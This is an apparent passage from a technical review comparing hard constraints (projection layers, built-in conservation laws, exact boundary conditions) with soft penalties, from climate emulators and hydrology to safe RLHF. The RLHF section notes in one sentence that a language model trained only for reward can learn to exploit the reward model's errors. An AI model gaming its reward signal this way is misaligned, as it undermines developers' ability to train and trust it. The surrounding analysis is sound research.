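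In their best-known comparison, Min and Azizan trained networks to learn a function between −2 and 2. The function's values had to stay on one side of a known boundary, which differed across four parts of this range. The 50 training points all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. A second experiment used training data from the whole range.

| Method | Mean squared error, middle data | Largest violation, middle data | Mean squared error, full data | Largest violation, full data | Training time, middle data (s) |
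|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| Soft penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.9 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 15.7 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 5.6 |

With data only from the middle of the range, HardNet's error was about a fifteenth of the soft method's. With data from the whole range, that advantage disappeared, although HardNet was still the only method that never violated the constraints.

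The first result reflects missing data more than any general advantage of hard constraints. The soft penalty applied only at the training points, so the soft network received no information about the limits outside the middle, whereas HardNet enforced them everywhere. The limits also follow the true function so closely that a prediction exactly on the limit would be wrong by at most 1.25 anywhere beyond the training data. A fairer soft baseline would have penalised violations at unlabelled points across the whole range, as PINNs do. It might have closed much of the gap, though it would not have guaranteed that predictions stayed within the limits.

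On a harder version of DC3's optimisation problem, with sines in the objective, HardNet satisfied every constraint and reached an objective of −14.10, close to the solver's −14.28 and better than DC3's −12.57. Training took 1,344 seconds, compared with 3,607 for DC3, but that was about 17 times as long as the 78 seconds for a soft penalty. Prediction took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the soft penalty and 1,182 for the solver. The network trained with the soft penalty violated all 50 equality constraints, by up to 0.4.

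In a third test, the networks steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. HardNet's routes scored about 8% worse than the soft method's on the objective being minimized, but the soft method's routes violated the safety limits. Training took about 6 hours with HardNet and a little over 4 hours with the soft method.

### Nonlinear constraints

HardNet's formula needs linear constraints. HardNet++, which Goertzen and colleagues introduced in April 2026, handles nonlinear ones by linearising them repeatedly. Each round applies

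y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ+εI)⁻¹r

where r lists the violations, J contains the slopes of the constraints at the current y, and I is the identity matrix. The damping term ε is a small positive number that shortens the steps and keeps the calculation stable when constraints are nearly parallel. It also lets the correction move slightly towards or away from the boundaries of constraints that the output already satisfies. Without this freedom, the procedure can get stuck outside a curved feasible set.

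For example, suppose the two numbers are coordinates that must lie within 3 of the origin, so y₁² + y₂² can be at most 9. At (3, 2), the sum is 13 and the violation is 4. With ε = 0.3, the first round reduces the violation to about 0.33 and the second to about 0.005.

This uses the same linearisation idea as the pose experiment, but in a much easier setting, because the correction changes a few outputs instead of millions of parameters and every round uses the same complete set of constraints. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially if the constraints are smooth, the violated ones stay sufficiently independent, and ε exceeds a threshold that depends on the curvature of the squared violation.

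The task in the experiment was to plan ten moves of a wheeled robot around an obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. HardNet++ used 500 rounds of correction. The table gives results for 100 starting positions, including the average amount by which the plan's objective value exceeded the solver's.

| Method | Average excess cost | Largest violation, motion equations | Largest violation, obstacle limit |
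|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| DC3 | 13.6% | 0 | 0.066 |
| Soft penalty | 24.8% | 0.209 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ had by far the lowest cost, but it did not satisfy the constraints exactly even after 500 rounds. DC3 satisfied the motion equations exactly because it computed some of the variables from them. The experiment set ε to 0.3, whereas the proof would require a value above 1 if the software uses the motion equations as printed in the paper. The proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work, though the guarantee doesn't cover this experiment.

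Some constraints have no simple projection but can be written as the intersection of sets that do. *LMI-Net* (2026) enforces inequalities between matrices, which often appear in proofs that a control system is stable. Its layer alternates between projecting onto two simpler sets until it approaches a point in both. As with HardNet++, more rounds of computation leave a smaller violation.

### Lost gradient directions

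A projection layer can stop training too early when the constraint is an inequality. Suppose the constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, the correct output is (1, 1), and the raw output is (3, 3). The layer returns (2, 2), where the gradient of the loss is also (2, 2). This gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and backpropagation through the layer removes the perpendicular component, leaving a gradient of zero. Training stops at (2, 2), although (1, 1) is feasible and has no error. Moving the raw output slightly toward (1, 1), for example to (2.9, 2.9), doesn't reduce the error because the layer still returns (2, 2).

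Min and Azizan show that HardNet has the same weakness. In a small experiment with one training example and a learning rate of 0.01, training got stuck on the boundary. It got unstuck when they used a learning rate of 0.1, or when they added a second example whose gradient moved the shared parameters. They consider the problem rare when training uses batches of examples. As a precaution, an engineer can first train the network with a penalty and without the layer, so that most raw outputs are already feasible when the layer is switched on.

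Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, change the layer instead. Their layer draws a line from an anchor point well inside the feasible set to the raw output. If the raw output is infeasible, the layer returns a point on this line just inside the boundary, and the further away the raw output is, the closer this point is to the boundary. Different raw outputs therefore give different results, and the gradient never disappears merely because the raw output is infeasible.

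With the anchor at (0, 0) and one suitable choice of scaling, the raw output (3, 3) gives (1.9, 1.9) and (4, 4) gives (1.94, 1.94). Training can now get back to (1, 1). But at (3, 3), a small move of the raw output along the line moves the result only 6% as far, so the first steps may be slow.

The drawback is that the layer can never return a point exactly on the boundary. In the two-number example, the best feasible output, (2.5, 1.5), is on the boundary, so the raw output would have to grow without limit to approach it. Schneider and Kuhn bound the resulting loss when weight decay or something similar limits the size of the raw output. Their layer did particularly well at choosing investment portfolios and was much faster at prediction than layers that solve an optimisation problem.

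### Constraints that a layer cannot enforce

No layer can return a feasible output if none exists. If two scales require totals of 4 and 4.2, the two rows of A are identical, so AAᵀ has no inverse and HardNet's formula cannot be computed. HardNet++ still returns an answer because it uses damping, but its total settles at 4.1, which violates both constraints. When the limits depend on the input, such a conflict may appear only after the network is in use, for a few unusual inputs. Software that relies on the layer should therefore check how much each output still violates the constraints.

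Other constraints involve more than one output. A layer that processes one input at a time can't ensure that class 0 has an average probability of at least 70% over many inputs. It could force every probability to at least 70%, but that is a much stricter requirement. Differential equations pose a similar problem because they involve derivatives, which can't be fixed by correcting the value at one point. Ramirez and colleagues note that methods such as projection need a structure that modern deep learning problems often lack, and use multipliers as their main example of an alternative.

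### Adding the layer after training

Adding the correction only at prediction can give worse outputs than training with the layer in place. Suppose errors in y₂ matter nine times as much as errors in y₁, so the loss is (y₁−3)² + 9(y₂−2)². A network trained without the layer predicts (3, 2), which projection changes to (2.5, 1.5), with a loss of 2.5. The best feasible output is (2.1, 1.9), with a loss of 0.9. Training with the layer can reach this output by finding a raw output such as (2.6, 2.4), which the layer then corrects. If both errors mattered equally, the two approaches would give the same answer, because the projection and the loss would use the same measure of distance.

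The benefit of training with DC3's correction depends heavily on the problem. In the quadratic programs, using the correction only after training worsened the objective from −13.46 to −1.39. Removing it altogether gave −1.23, so the late correction did little damage; the networks had already learned poor solutions by training without it. On the electricity grid, the objective was 3.82 whether or not training included the correction, perhaps because the inequality limits there were easier to satisfy.

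*Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* warns that relying on a projection can increase overfitting, because the network may learn complicated raw outputs that make sense only after they are projected. In the two-number example, (102.5, 101.5) gives the same result as (3, 2), so the loss is the same for both. A small penalty on the raw violation would favour the simpler output, (3, 2). The exact weight of this penalty would matter much less than in a purely soft method, because the layer still guarantees the constraint.

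## Does obeying prior knowledge cost accuracy?

Enforcing a true constraint need not reduce accuracy, and correcting a finished prediction to satisfy one can make that prediction more accurate. Accuracy can fall if the data contradict the constraint or if the enforcement method makes the network harder to train. Many published comparisons change the prior knowledge, the enforcement method and the amount of tuning at once, so it is often unclear which change affected accuracy.

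### What can be proved

In the two-number example, projecting the prediction (3, 2) onto the constraint y₁ + y₂ = 4 gives (2.5, 1.5). Suppose the true values are (2.8, 1.2), which add up to 4. The projection then reduces the squared error from 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

The error never rises if the feasible set is convex and contains the truth. Let f be the prediction, p the nearest feasible point and t the truth. Then

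|f−t|² = |f−p|² + |p−t|² + 2(f−p)·(p−t)

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, a small move from p towards t would reach a point closer to f. That point would also be feasible, because the set is convex, so p would not be the nearest feasible point to f. The squared error therefore falls by at least |f−p|², the squared distance that the projection moves the prediction. For a linear equality, the last term is zero and the squared error falls by exactly that amount, which is 0.5 here.

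If the truth violates the constraint, the projection can increase the error. For a truth of (3, 2.1), the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.61. But an inexact constraint can still help. This projection changes the total from 5 to 4 without changing the difference between the two numbers, so it reduces the error whenever the true total is closer to 4 than to 5.

The guarantee applies only to the total squared error, so the error of a single output can still rise. With the truth at (2.8, 1.2), the squared error of y₁ rises from 0.04 to 0.09, while that of y₂ falls from 0.64 to 0.09. The guarantee also applies only to the nearest feasible point. Keeping y₁ at 3 and computing y₂ as 1 also satisfies the constraint, but if the truth is (2.2, 1.8), this raises the total squared error from 0.68 to 1.28.

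A constraint that is not convex can reduce accuracy even if it is true. Suppose a quantity is always −1 or 1, and both are equally likely whatever the input. Predicting 0 has an expected squared error of 1, while predicting either feasible value has an expected squared error of 2. This can't happen with a convex constraint, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome, and an average of points in a convex set is also in the set.

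None of this shows how a constraint will affect training. The constraint changes the path of gradient descent, so the network may end up with better or worse parameters than it would have without one.

### A climate emulator with four conservation laws

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are much wider than most clouds, so they need a separate rule for how clouds move heat and water within each column of air. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2021), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues trained neural networks to supply this rule. Their data came from a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet, with 42 million air columns each for training, validation and testing.

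Each network took 304 numbers describing a column of atmosphere and predicted 218, including heating and moistening rates at 30 heights. The correct outputs obey four conservation laws, for energy, water, solar radiation and the infrared radiation the planet emits. Violations matter because the warming effect of greenhouse gases is small compared with the energy flowing through the atmosphere. A network that creates a little energy at every step could swamp that effect in a long simulation.

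The team compared an unconstrained network with two kinds of constrained network. The soft version minimised

α × (mean squared violation) + (1 − α) × (mean squared error)

for various weights α between 0 and 1. The hard version predicted 214 of the outputs and computed the other four from the laws, both in training and afterwards. All the networks had the same basic design, with about 1.3 million parameters in the standard version. The table gives the results in W²/m⁴, the square of a unit of energy flow.

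| Model | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 149 | 90 |
| Penalty, α = 0.01 | 151 | 38 |
| Penalty, α = 0.99 | 380 | 3.0 |
| Laws built in | 152 | 0.00000000085 |
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |

As the penalty weight increased, violations and accuracy both steadily decreased. At α = 0.99, the network was less accurate than linear regression and still did not satisfy the laws exactly. The network with the laws built in satisfied them to within rounding error, and its mean squared error was only 2% above that of the best unconstrained network.

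The laws themselves therefore do not cause the trade-off. They are linear in the outputs, and so convex, which means the most accurate possible prediction satisfies them even when the outcome is partly random, as rainfall is here. The soft networks lost accuracy because a heavy penalty leaves little weight for the prediction error. At α = 0.99, the error makes up 1% of the objective's weight, and the penalty is the same for all outputs that satisfy the four laws, however inaccurate they are.

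Even the remaining gap of 3, between errors of 149 and 152, comes from the enforcement method. Projecting the best unconstrained network's outputs onto the laws would have satisfied all four with an error of at most 149, provided that the simulated data obey the laws exactly, as Beucler and colleagues assume. They attribute the gap to harder optimisation and to larger errors in the four computed outputs. Tuning may also account for some of it, because 149 is the error of the most accurate unconstrained network they found, while 152 is the error of their reference design for the hard version.

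### Errors in the computed outputs

An output computed from a conservation law absorbs the errors of the other outputs. If a network predicts 29 heating rates and computes the 30th from the total, any excess in the 29 becomes a shortfall in the 30th. Beucler and colleagues trained five networks that used conservation laws to compute the heating and moistening rates at different heights. Each network was less accurate at the heights where it did this, although all five had similar errors overall.

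They reduced this bias by giving the computed outputs more weight in the prediction error. Doubling the weight largely solved the problem and slightly reduced overall accuracy. Multiplying it by 20 raised the overall squared error to about 240. Even with a hard constraint, then, the engineer still has to choose a weight, but it determines how the errors are distributed among the outputs, not whether the network satisfies the laws.

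The team also tried excluding the four outputs from training and computing them from the laws afterwards. The overall error stayed within 3% of the error with the laws built in, but the computed outputs were usually much less accurate. In one pair of networks, the squared error of a computed moistening rate was 240 with this method and 44 when training included that rate. Both methods use the same laws and differ only in when they apply them, so the comparison is fairly clean evidence for including the constraint in training.

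Constrained networks better predicted the combined heating and moistening term in the energy law, but they did not better predict rainfall or the individual rates that make up that term. Similarly, in the two-number example, the projection corrects the total but can make one of the numbers less accurate.

### A warmer climate

In an earlier study, *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network that obeys physical laws also works in conditions it has never seen. They trained similar networks on three months of simulated climate, then warmed the ocean surface by 4°C. The units are the same as before.

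| Network | Error, original climate | Error, warmer climate | Violation, original climate | Violation, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Penalty, α = 0.01 | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Penalty, α = 0.5 | 177 | 496 | 5.0 | 470 |
| Laws built in | 169 | 567 | 0.0000000007 | 0.000000002 |

All three constrained networks were more accurate than the unconstrained one in the warmer climate. The network with the light penalty had the lowest error in both climates, although its lead of 2 in the original climate is too small to mean much. Only the network with built-in laws still satisfied them in the warmer climate. With half the weight on the penalty, the violation was small in the original climate but about 90 times larger in the warmer one.

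The network that obeyed the laws exactly still predicted poorly. Its squared error more than tripled, and both soft networks did better. Conservation of energy fixes the total heating in a column, but not how clouds distribute that heat at temperatures outside the training data. The 2021 paper is therefore more cautious than the earlier one and warns that obeying conservation laws doesn't guarantee good predictions far from the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate.

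The two studies also suggest how much the accuracy lost to a hard constraint depends on the rest of the training. Building in the same laws raised the squared error by 8% in the 2019 study and by 2% in the 2021 study, which used a full year of data and a more thorough search for good settings.

### Later weather and climate models

Other groups have found that conservation laws can improve accuracy. Harder, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling*, trained networks to turn coarse climate maps into detailed ones. A final layer forces the fine cells inside each coarse cell to average to the coarse value. This improved standard accuracy measures as well as consistency. This is a favourable case because researchers often make the coarse map by averaging the detailed one, which makes the constraint exactly true of the data.

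Weather forecasting is a harder test, because the model feeds each forecast back in to produce the next one and small imbalances can build up. In *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) modified a version of the forecasting model FuXi to correct the total mass of dry air, the water budget and the total energy of the atmosphere. The corrections improved forecasts, with larger gains further ahead. Rainfall forecasts improved most, because the corrected model falsely predicted drizzle less often.

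A global correction of this kind changes a few totals and leaves the network to predict the weather pattern, so it can do little harm to accuracy. The gains at longer range are also consistent with the corrections stopping imbalances from accumulating. An emulator tested on one step at a time, like the one in the 2021 study, would show much less of this benefit.

### Hard and soft boundary conditions in PINNs

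When a PINN solves a known equation, the true solution satisfies the boundary conditions, so any difference in accuracy between hard and soft enforcement must come from the training or the form of the network. Two comparisons from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

Rucker and Erickson (2026), in *Exact Boundary Enforcement Along Implicit Geometries for Physics-Informed, Deep Learning Problems*, simulated waves in an elastic square. They used a second-order form of the equations, with displacement as the unknown, and a first-order form, with velocity and stress as the unknowns. They tested each form with motion specified on all four sides, and with motion specified on two sides and forces on the other two. The table gives the average relative error over ten sets of training points.

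| Unknowns | Boundary data | All conditions soft | All conditions hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Motion | 0.57% | 0.14% |
| Displacement | Motion and forces | 0.20% | 5.1% |
| Velocity and stress | Motion | 0.052% | 0.15% |
| Velocity and stress | Motion and forces | 0.037% | 0.19% |

Soft enforcement was more accurate in three of the four cases, and hard enforcement was about four times as accurate in the other. The paper's overall conclusion, that soft enforcement is more accurate and hard enforcement is faster, leaves out this exception.

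The largest gap comes from third derivatives in training. Force depends on the derivative of displacement, so an output formula that satisfies a force condition exactly must contain a derivative of the network. The equation then differentiates that formula twice. When the network also outputs stress, the force condition needs no derivative, and the hard version's error falls from 5.1% to 0.19%. Both formulations use the same knowledge and give the same guarantee, so the formulation mattered far more than the choice between hard and soft constraints.

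In the displacement problem with only motion specified, using hard conditions on some sides and soft ones on others gave errors of 1.9% to 7.5%, worse than all hard or all soft conditions.

Hard enforcement took a little over half as long as soft enforcement (50 seconds against 92 for the velocity problem with only motion specified) because there were no boundary points to evaluate. Every run had the same number of steps, but the hard version could have taken about twice as many in the time the soft version needed, so the table probably understates what it can achieve in a fixed time. The soft version may also have had room to improve, because Rucker and Erickson added its loss terms without weights.

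*A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower errors with hard boundaries than with soft ones. On a Poisson equation with a sine-shaped solution, the standard PINN had a relative error of 0.0067% with hard boundaries and 0.75% with soft ones, about 110 times as much. On a more difficult equation, whose source grows exponentially with the solution, the errors were 0.74% with hard boundaries and 5.7% with soft ones. These figures are for the coarsest grid of training points.

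For fairness, Guo and colleagues trained both versions with the same small network, 20,000 steps and equal loss weights. But a hard boundary removes a loss term and the need to weight it, so settings that suit the hard version may be poor for the soft one. They say that the soft results are not the best that soft boundaries can achieve, and that longer training could improve them. The experiment shows that hard boundaries are much easier to use without tuning, which is a real advantage, but not how the two would compare after an engineer had tuned both.

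The optimiser may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Guo and colleagues trained with Adam, whereas Rucker and Erickson used L-BFGS, which works better with the uneven curvature that a boundary penalty can add. The equations and networks also differed, so a proper test would run both optimisers on the same problem.

### When the output formula contains the answer

Hard boundary conditions can bring in much more knowledge than the boundary values. The previous section's formula for the rod has the general form u = h + m × N, where h matches the boundary values, m is zero on the boundary and N is the network. Inside the domain, h can be anything. If the researcher uses the exact solution as h, then h is correct throughout the domain as well as on the boundary.

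One of Guo and colleagues' test problems has the exact solution tan(x + y), and their formula for the hard version uses that solution as h. Even if the network always outputs zero, the formula gives between 92% and 100% of the exact value at every point. On the coarsest grid, the hard version's error was more than 500 times smaller than the soft version's, but this shows little about boundary enforcement because the hard version's formula already contains the solution.

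The problem is more serious in *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving*, which reports that hard boundaries reduced the relative error on the Burgers equation from about 5×10⁻⁶ to 7×10⁻⁸. In the Burgers test, h is the exact solution for all positions and times, and the last layer of N starts at zero, so the prediction is exact before training begins. A boundary value of 1 at both ends would have justified only h = 1. In another test, on a travelling wave, the exact solution is one of the network's inputs.

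*Reliability-Aware Hard--Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning*, a follow-up by some of the same authors, suggests how much such details matter. On a Poisson equation with the same exact solution and the same types of boundary condition, the first paper reports a relative error of 10⁻⁷ for the hard version and the follow-up reports 3.5%. The networks and training settings differ somewhat, but the gap is far larger than any reported gain from hard boundaries.

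The follow-up also has a fairer Burgers problem, with h = 1 and the solution 1 + 0.8 sin(4πx)e^(−t/2). The hard version satisfied the boundary values exactly but still had a relative error of 37%. Its formula is 1 + x(1−x)N, so N has to equal the sine term divided by x(1−x), which is a more awkward target than the sine term itself. At t = 0, the sine term stays between −0.8 and 0.8, but N has to go from about 10 at one end to −10 at the other, with smaller swings in between.

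Multiplying N by the output of a second small network, which can vary between 0.1 and 1, reduced the error to 0.5%. The boundary values were exact in both versions. The new version also used adaptive loss weights, but in the paper's separate tests, most of the improvement came from the extra factor. A poor result with a hard constraint can therefore mean that the formula is hard to train, and an engineer should try another formula before giving up the guarantee.

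### Scarce data and slightly wrong constraints

Prior knowledge is most useful when data is scarce, because it provides information that would otherwise have to come from the data. Slightly wrong knowledge also helps most when data is scarce, but only to a limited extent.

Suppose someone weighs each of the two masses n times, on a scale whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, and averages the readings for each mass. The two averages have a combined expected squared error of 2 × 0.25/n. Projecting them onto a total of 4 kg removes the random error in the total, which accounts for half of that combined error. If the true total is 4.1 kg, the projection also adds a fixed squared error of 0.1²/2, or 0.005, regardless of n.

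| Weighings of each mass | No constraint | Projected, true total 4 | Projected, true total 4.1 | Best penalty, true total 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.0545 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |
| 500 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0055 | 0.00095 |

With 5 weighings, the wrong constraint is almost as good as the right one. With 50, it neither helps nor harms. With 500, it makes the squared error more than five times as large as with no constraint. The benefit of the right constraint also shrinks in absolute terms, from 0.05 to 0.0005.

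A soft constraint does best when the knowledge is only approximate. The best penalty weight here is 5 for 5 weighings, 0.5 for 50 and 0.05 for 500, so it is inversely proportional to the number of weighings. Finding this weight requires knowing roughly how wrong the constraint is. An engineer who also knew the direction of the error would change the total to 4.1 instead.

This helps explain why some of the experiments found so little benefit. The climate networks had 42 million examples that already obeyed the laws, and the labels in the 2017 pose study already reflected the symmetry of the body. HardNet's large advantage appeared only when part of the range had no training data.

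### Logical constraints on classifiers

Logical rules give a cleaner test of the effect of scarce data, because a rule such as "every image shows exactly one digit" is true of every example. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) turned this rule into a penalty in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. They treated the network's output for each digit as the probability of a separate yes-or-no answer. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that exactly one answer is yes.

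With two classes, if the network outputs 0.5 for each, the probability of exactly one yes is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the penalty is 0.69. If it outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the penalty falls to 0.20. The penalty therefore pushes the network to favour one class strongly, even on unlabelled images.

With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and the rest unlabelled, the penalty raised accuracy from about 78% to 98%. With 1,000 labels, it raised accuracy from 94% to 99%. With all 60,000 images labelled, the networks trained with and without the penalty both reached about 99.3%. The rule, the network and the method of enforcement stayed the same, so the benefit disappeared because of the additional labels.

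A generic penalty on uncertain predictions, with no reference to the rule, reached about 96% accuracy with 100 labels, so most of the improvement over the baseline came from using the unlabelled images to encourage confident predictions. The exact form of the rule added about two percentage points.

Networks with hard logical constraints can also be accurate. In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020) studied classes that contain other classes, as animal contains dog. If the network gives 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for animal, their output layer raises animal to 0.8, so a prediction can never include dog without animal. Training takes this layer into account, and the method outperformed earlier ones on a range of standard datasets. The constraint did not conflict with the data, because the labels obey the hierarchy by definition.

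### When the data contradict the constraint

Some accuracy loss is unavoidable if the data break the constraint. For example, the earlier two-class experiment required an average probability of 70%, but half of the training examples belonged to each class. That requirement was a choice, and the accuracy loss was a consequence of it. Conflicts between data and physical knowledge are harder to recognise, because measurements can violate a law that holds in the world.

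River forecasting is the best-studied case. The usual network is an LSTM, which reads weather data one day at a time and carries a memory from each day to the next. *MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that conserves mass, in which the memory cells represent stored water. Each day, the network divides the incoming rain among the cells in shares that add up to 1, moves water between the cells, and releases part of it. Some of the water can leave as evaporation instead of reaching the river, but the network cannot create any.

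Enforcing mass conservation can reduce accuracy when rain gauges miss some of the rain or snow, as they often do in wind. Suppose 1,000 mm of precipitation falls on a river basin in a year, the gauges record 900 mm, 150 mm evaporates and 850 mm reaches the river. A mass-conserving network can match the river flow only by underestimating evaporation at 50 mm. If only 80 mm had evaporated, 920 mm would have reached the river, and the network could not have matched that from 900 mm of recorded precipitation, whatever its parameters. An ordinary LSTM can learn to correct for the basin's low gauge readings.

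The early results were mixed. Hoedt and colleagues reported that the mass-conserving network predicted peak flows better than any previous model. *Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Predictions of Extreme Events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) found that adding mass conservation to an LSTM made it less accurate during extreme events, although both versions were still relatively accurate compared with two traditional models.

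Frame and co-workers then tested the measurement explanation directly in *On Strictly Enforced Mass Conservation Constraints for Modelling the Rainfall-Runoff Process* (2023). They used two rainfall datasets that disagree about the long-term total, so at least one must be wrong. Strict mass conservation appeared to reduce accuracy, and the ordinary LSTM learned to correct for errors in the rainfall data that varied with place and time.

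But mass conservation accounted for only a small part of the difference in accuracy between LSTMs and traditional hydrological models, which also conserve mass. Some hydrologists had suggested that LSTMs were more accurate mainly because they didn't have to conserve mass. The mass-conserving LSTM is a good test of that idea because it has the same constraint as the traditional models but otherwise differs from them, and it kept most of the LSTM's advantage. The traditional models' other assumptions must therefore reduce their accuracy more than mass conservation does.

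Whether the loss of accuracy matters depends on the use. A flood forecaster needs to predict the flow at the river gauge, so it does not matter if the network compensates for faulty rain gauges. Someone studying evaporation needs the water balance to be right, but a hard constraint would make the network underestimate evaporation to make up for the missing rain. Correcting the rainfall data, or letting the network estimate the gauge error separately, would address the cause in both cases.

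An engineer can also enforce one condition exactly and use a penalty for another that may be unreliable. *Reliability-Aware Hard--Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* tests this on a smoother Burgers problem, with exact boundary values and an initial state deliberately corrupted with ripples and with bumps near the ends. Enforcing that initial state exactly would have built the corruption into every prediction. Using a penalty instead let the network depart from the corrupted values, and the basic hard–soft version came within 0.17% of the clean solution. With the extra factor and adaptive weights, the error fell to 0.05%, and the equation ended with almost ten times the weight of the initial data. Both versions also benefited from a lower weight on the initial data near the ends, where the authors knew the bumps were.

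## How does the choice arise in training language models to be helpful and safe?

Developers who want a language model to be helpful without being harmful also have to choose between a penalty and a limit. Harmlessness can't be written as an equation, as conservation of energy can, so they train a second network to score how harmful the model's responses are, and then penalise or limit that score. Most of the methods below limit the average score, so a model can meet the limit and still occasionally produce severely harmful responses. All of the methods depend on the second network scoring harm correctly.

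### Reward, cost and drift

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. They then adjust the language model to raise its average reward. They can train a cost model in the same way, using judgements of which response is more harmful.

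The usual training loss models the probability that people pick the higher-scoring of two responses as 1/(1+e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. This is 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3. A score difference therefore measures how consistently people rank a pair, not how much better or worse one response is. If 95% of judgements agree in both cases, a curt reply and a polite one could differ in cost by 3, and so could instructions for making a poison and a refusal. The scores therefore can't determine how much reward is worth giving up to reduce the cost by one point. Comparisons also leave zero undefined, because adding the same number to every score changes none of the differences.

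A model trained only for reward can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers usually maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Penalizing this divergence with weight β is a soft constraint on drift.

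At the optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the starting model gives a good response 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and the good one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the good response rises to 40%, with β = 0.5 to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to almost 100%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the optimal model can still give the worse response more often if the starting model is poor enough. Here, that happens when β is above 0.72. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so a value of β that suits one reward model may be much too large or too small for another.

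### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a separate limit on harm instead of mixing it into the reward. Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe on the cost score, which measures harm, because training pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Separate rankings also made the crowdworkers more consistent, with 69.0% agreement on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

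The team first wrote the requirement as a cost of at most zero for every response. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin, and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the method for the memory and computation needed to train three models (reward, cost and language).

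Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. According to crowdworkers' labels, harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80% against the original. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the limit, because each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts researchers wrote to provoke harmful responses.

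A separate experiment compared the multiplier with fixed weights. The team trained models to maximise reward − ν × cost, using seven values for the fixed weight ν, and GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the starting model.

| Fixed weight ν | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | Improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1, 2 | Smaller improvements than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10, 100 | Improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

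A weight between the tested values might have matched Safe RLHF. A small example shows why such a weight should exist in principle. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start. A harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, a careful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With β = 1, the formula above gives the following optimal models.

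| Weight on cost | Harmful answer | Careful answer | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 2.64 | 1.08 |
| 0.45 | 37% | 52% | 11% | 2.15 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.60 | −0.97 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% | 1.01 | −1.49 |

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average cost of the optimal model never rises as the weight increases. The KL penalty also makes the optimal model unique for each weight. If the model can represent any distribution of responses, some fixed weight therefore gives the constrained solution for any cost limit that the model can stay strictly below. In this idealised case, the advantage of a multiplier is that it finds the weight in one run. A real network can't represent every distribution, so the proof does not apply to it.

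### What an average limit allows

In the table, a weight of 0.45 keeps the average cost within the limit of zero, but the model still gives the harmful answer 37% of the time. The low costs of the careful answer and the refusal offset the high cost of the harmful one.

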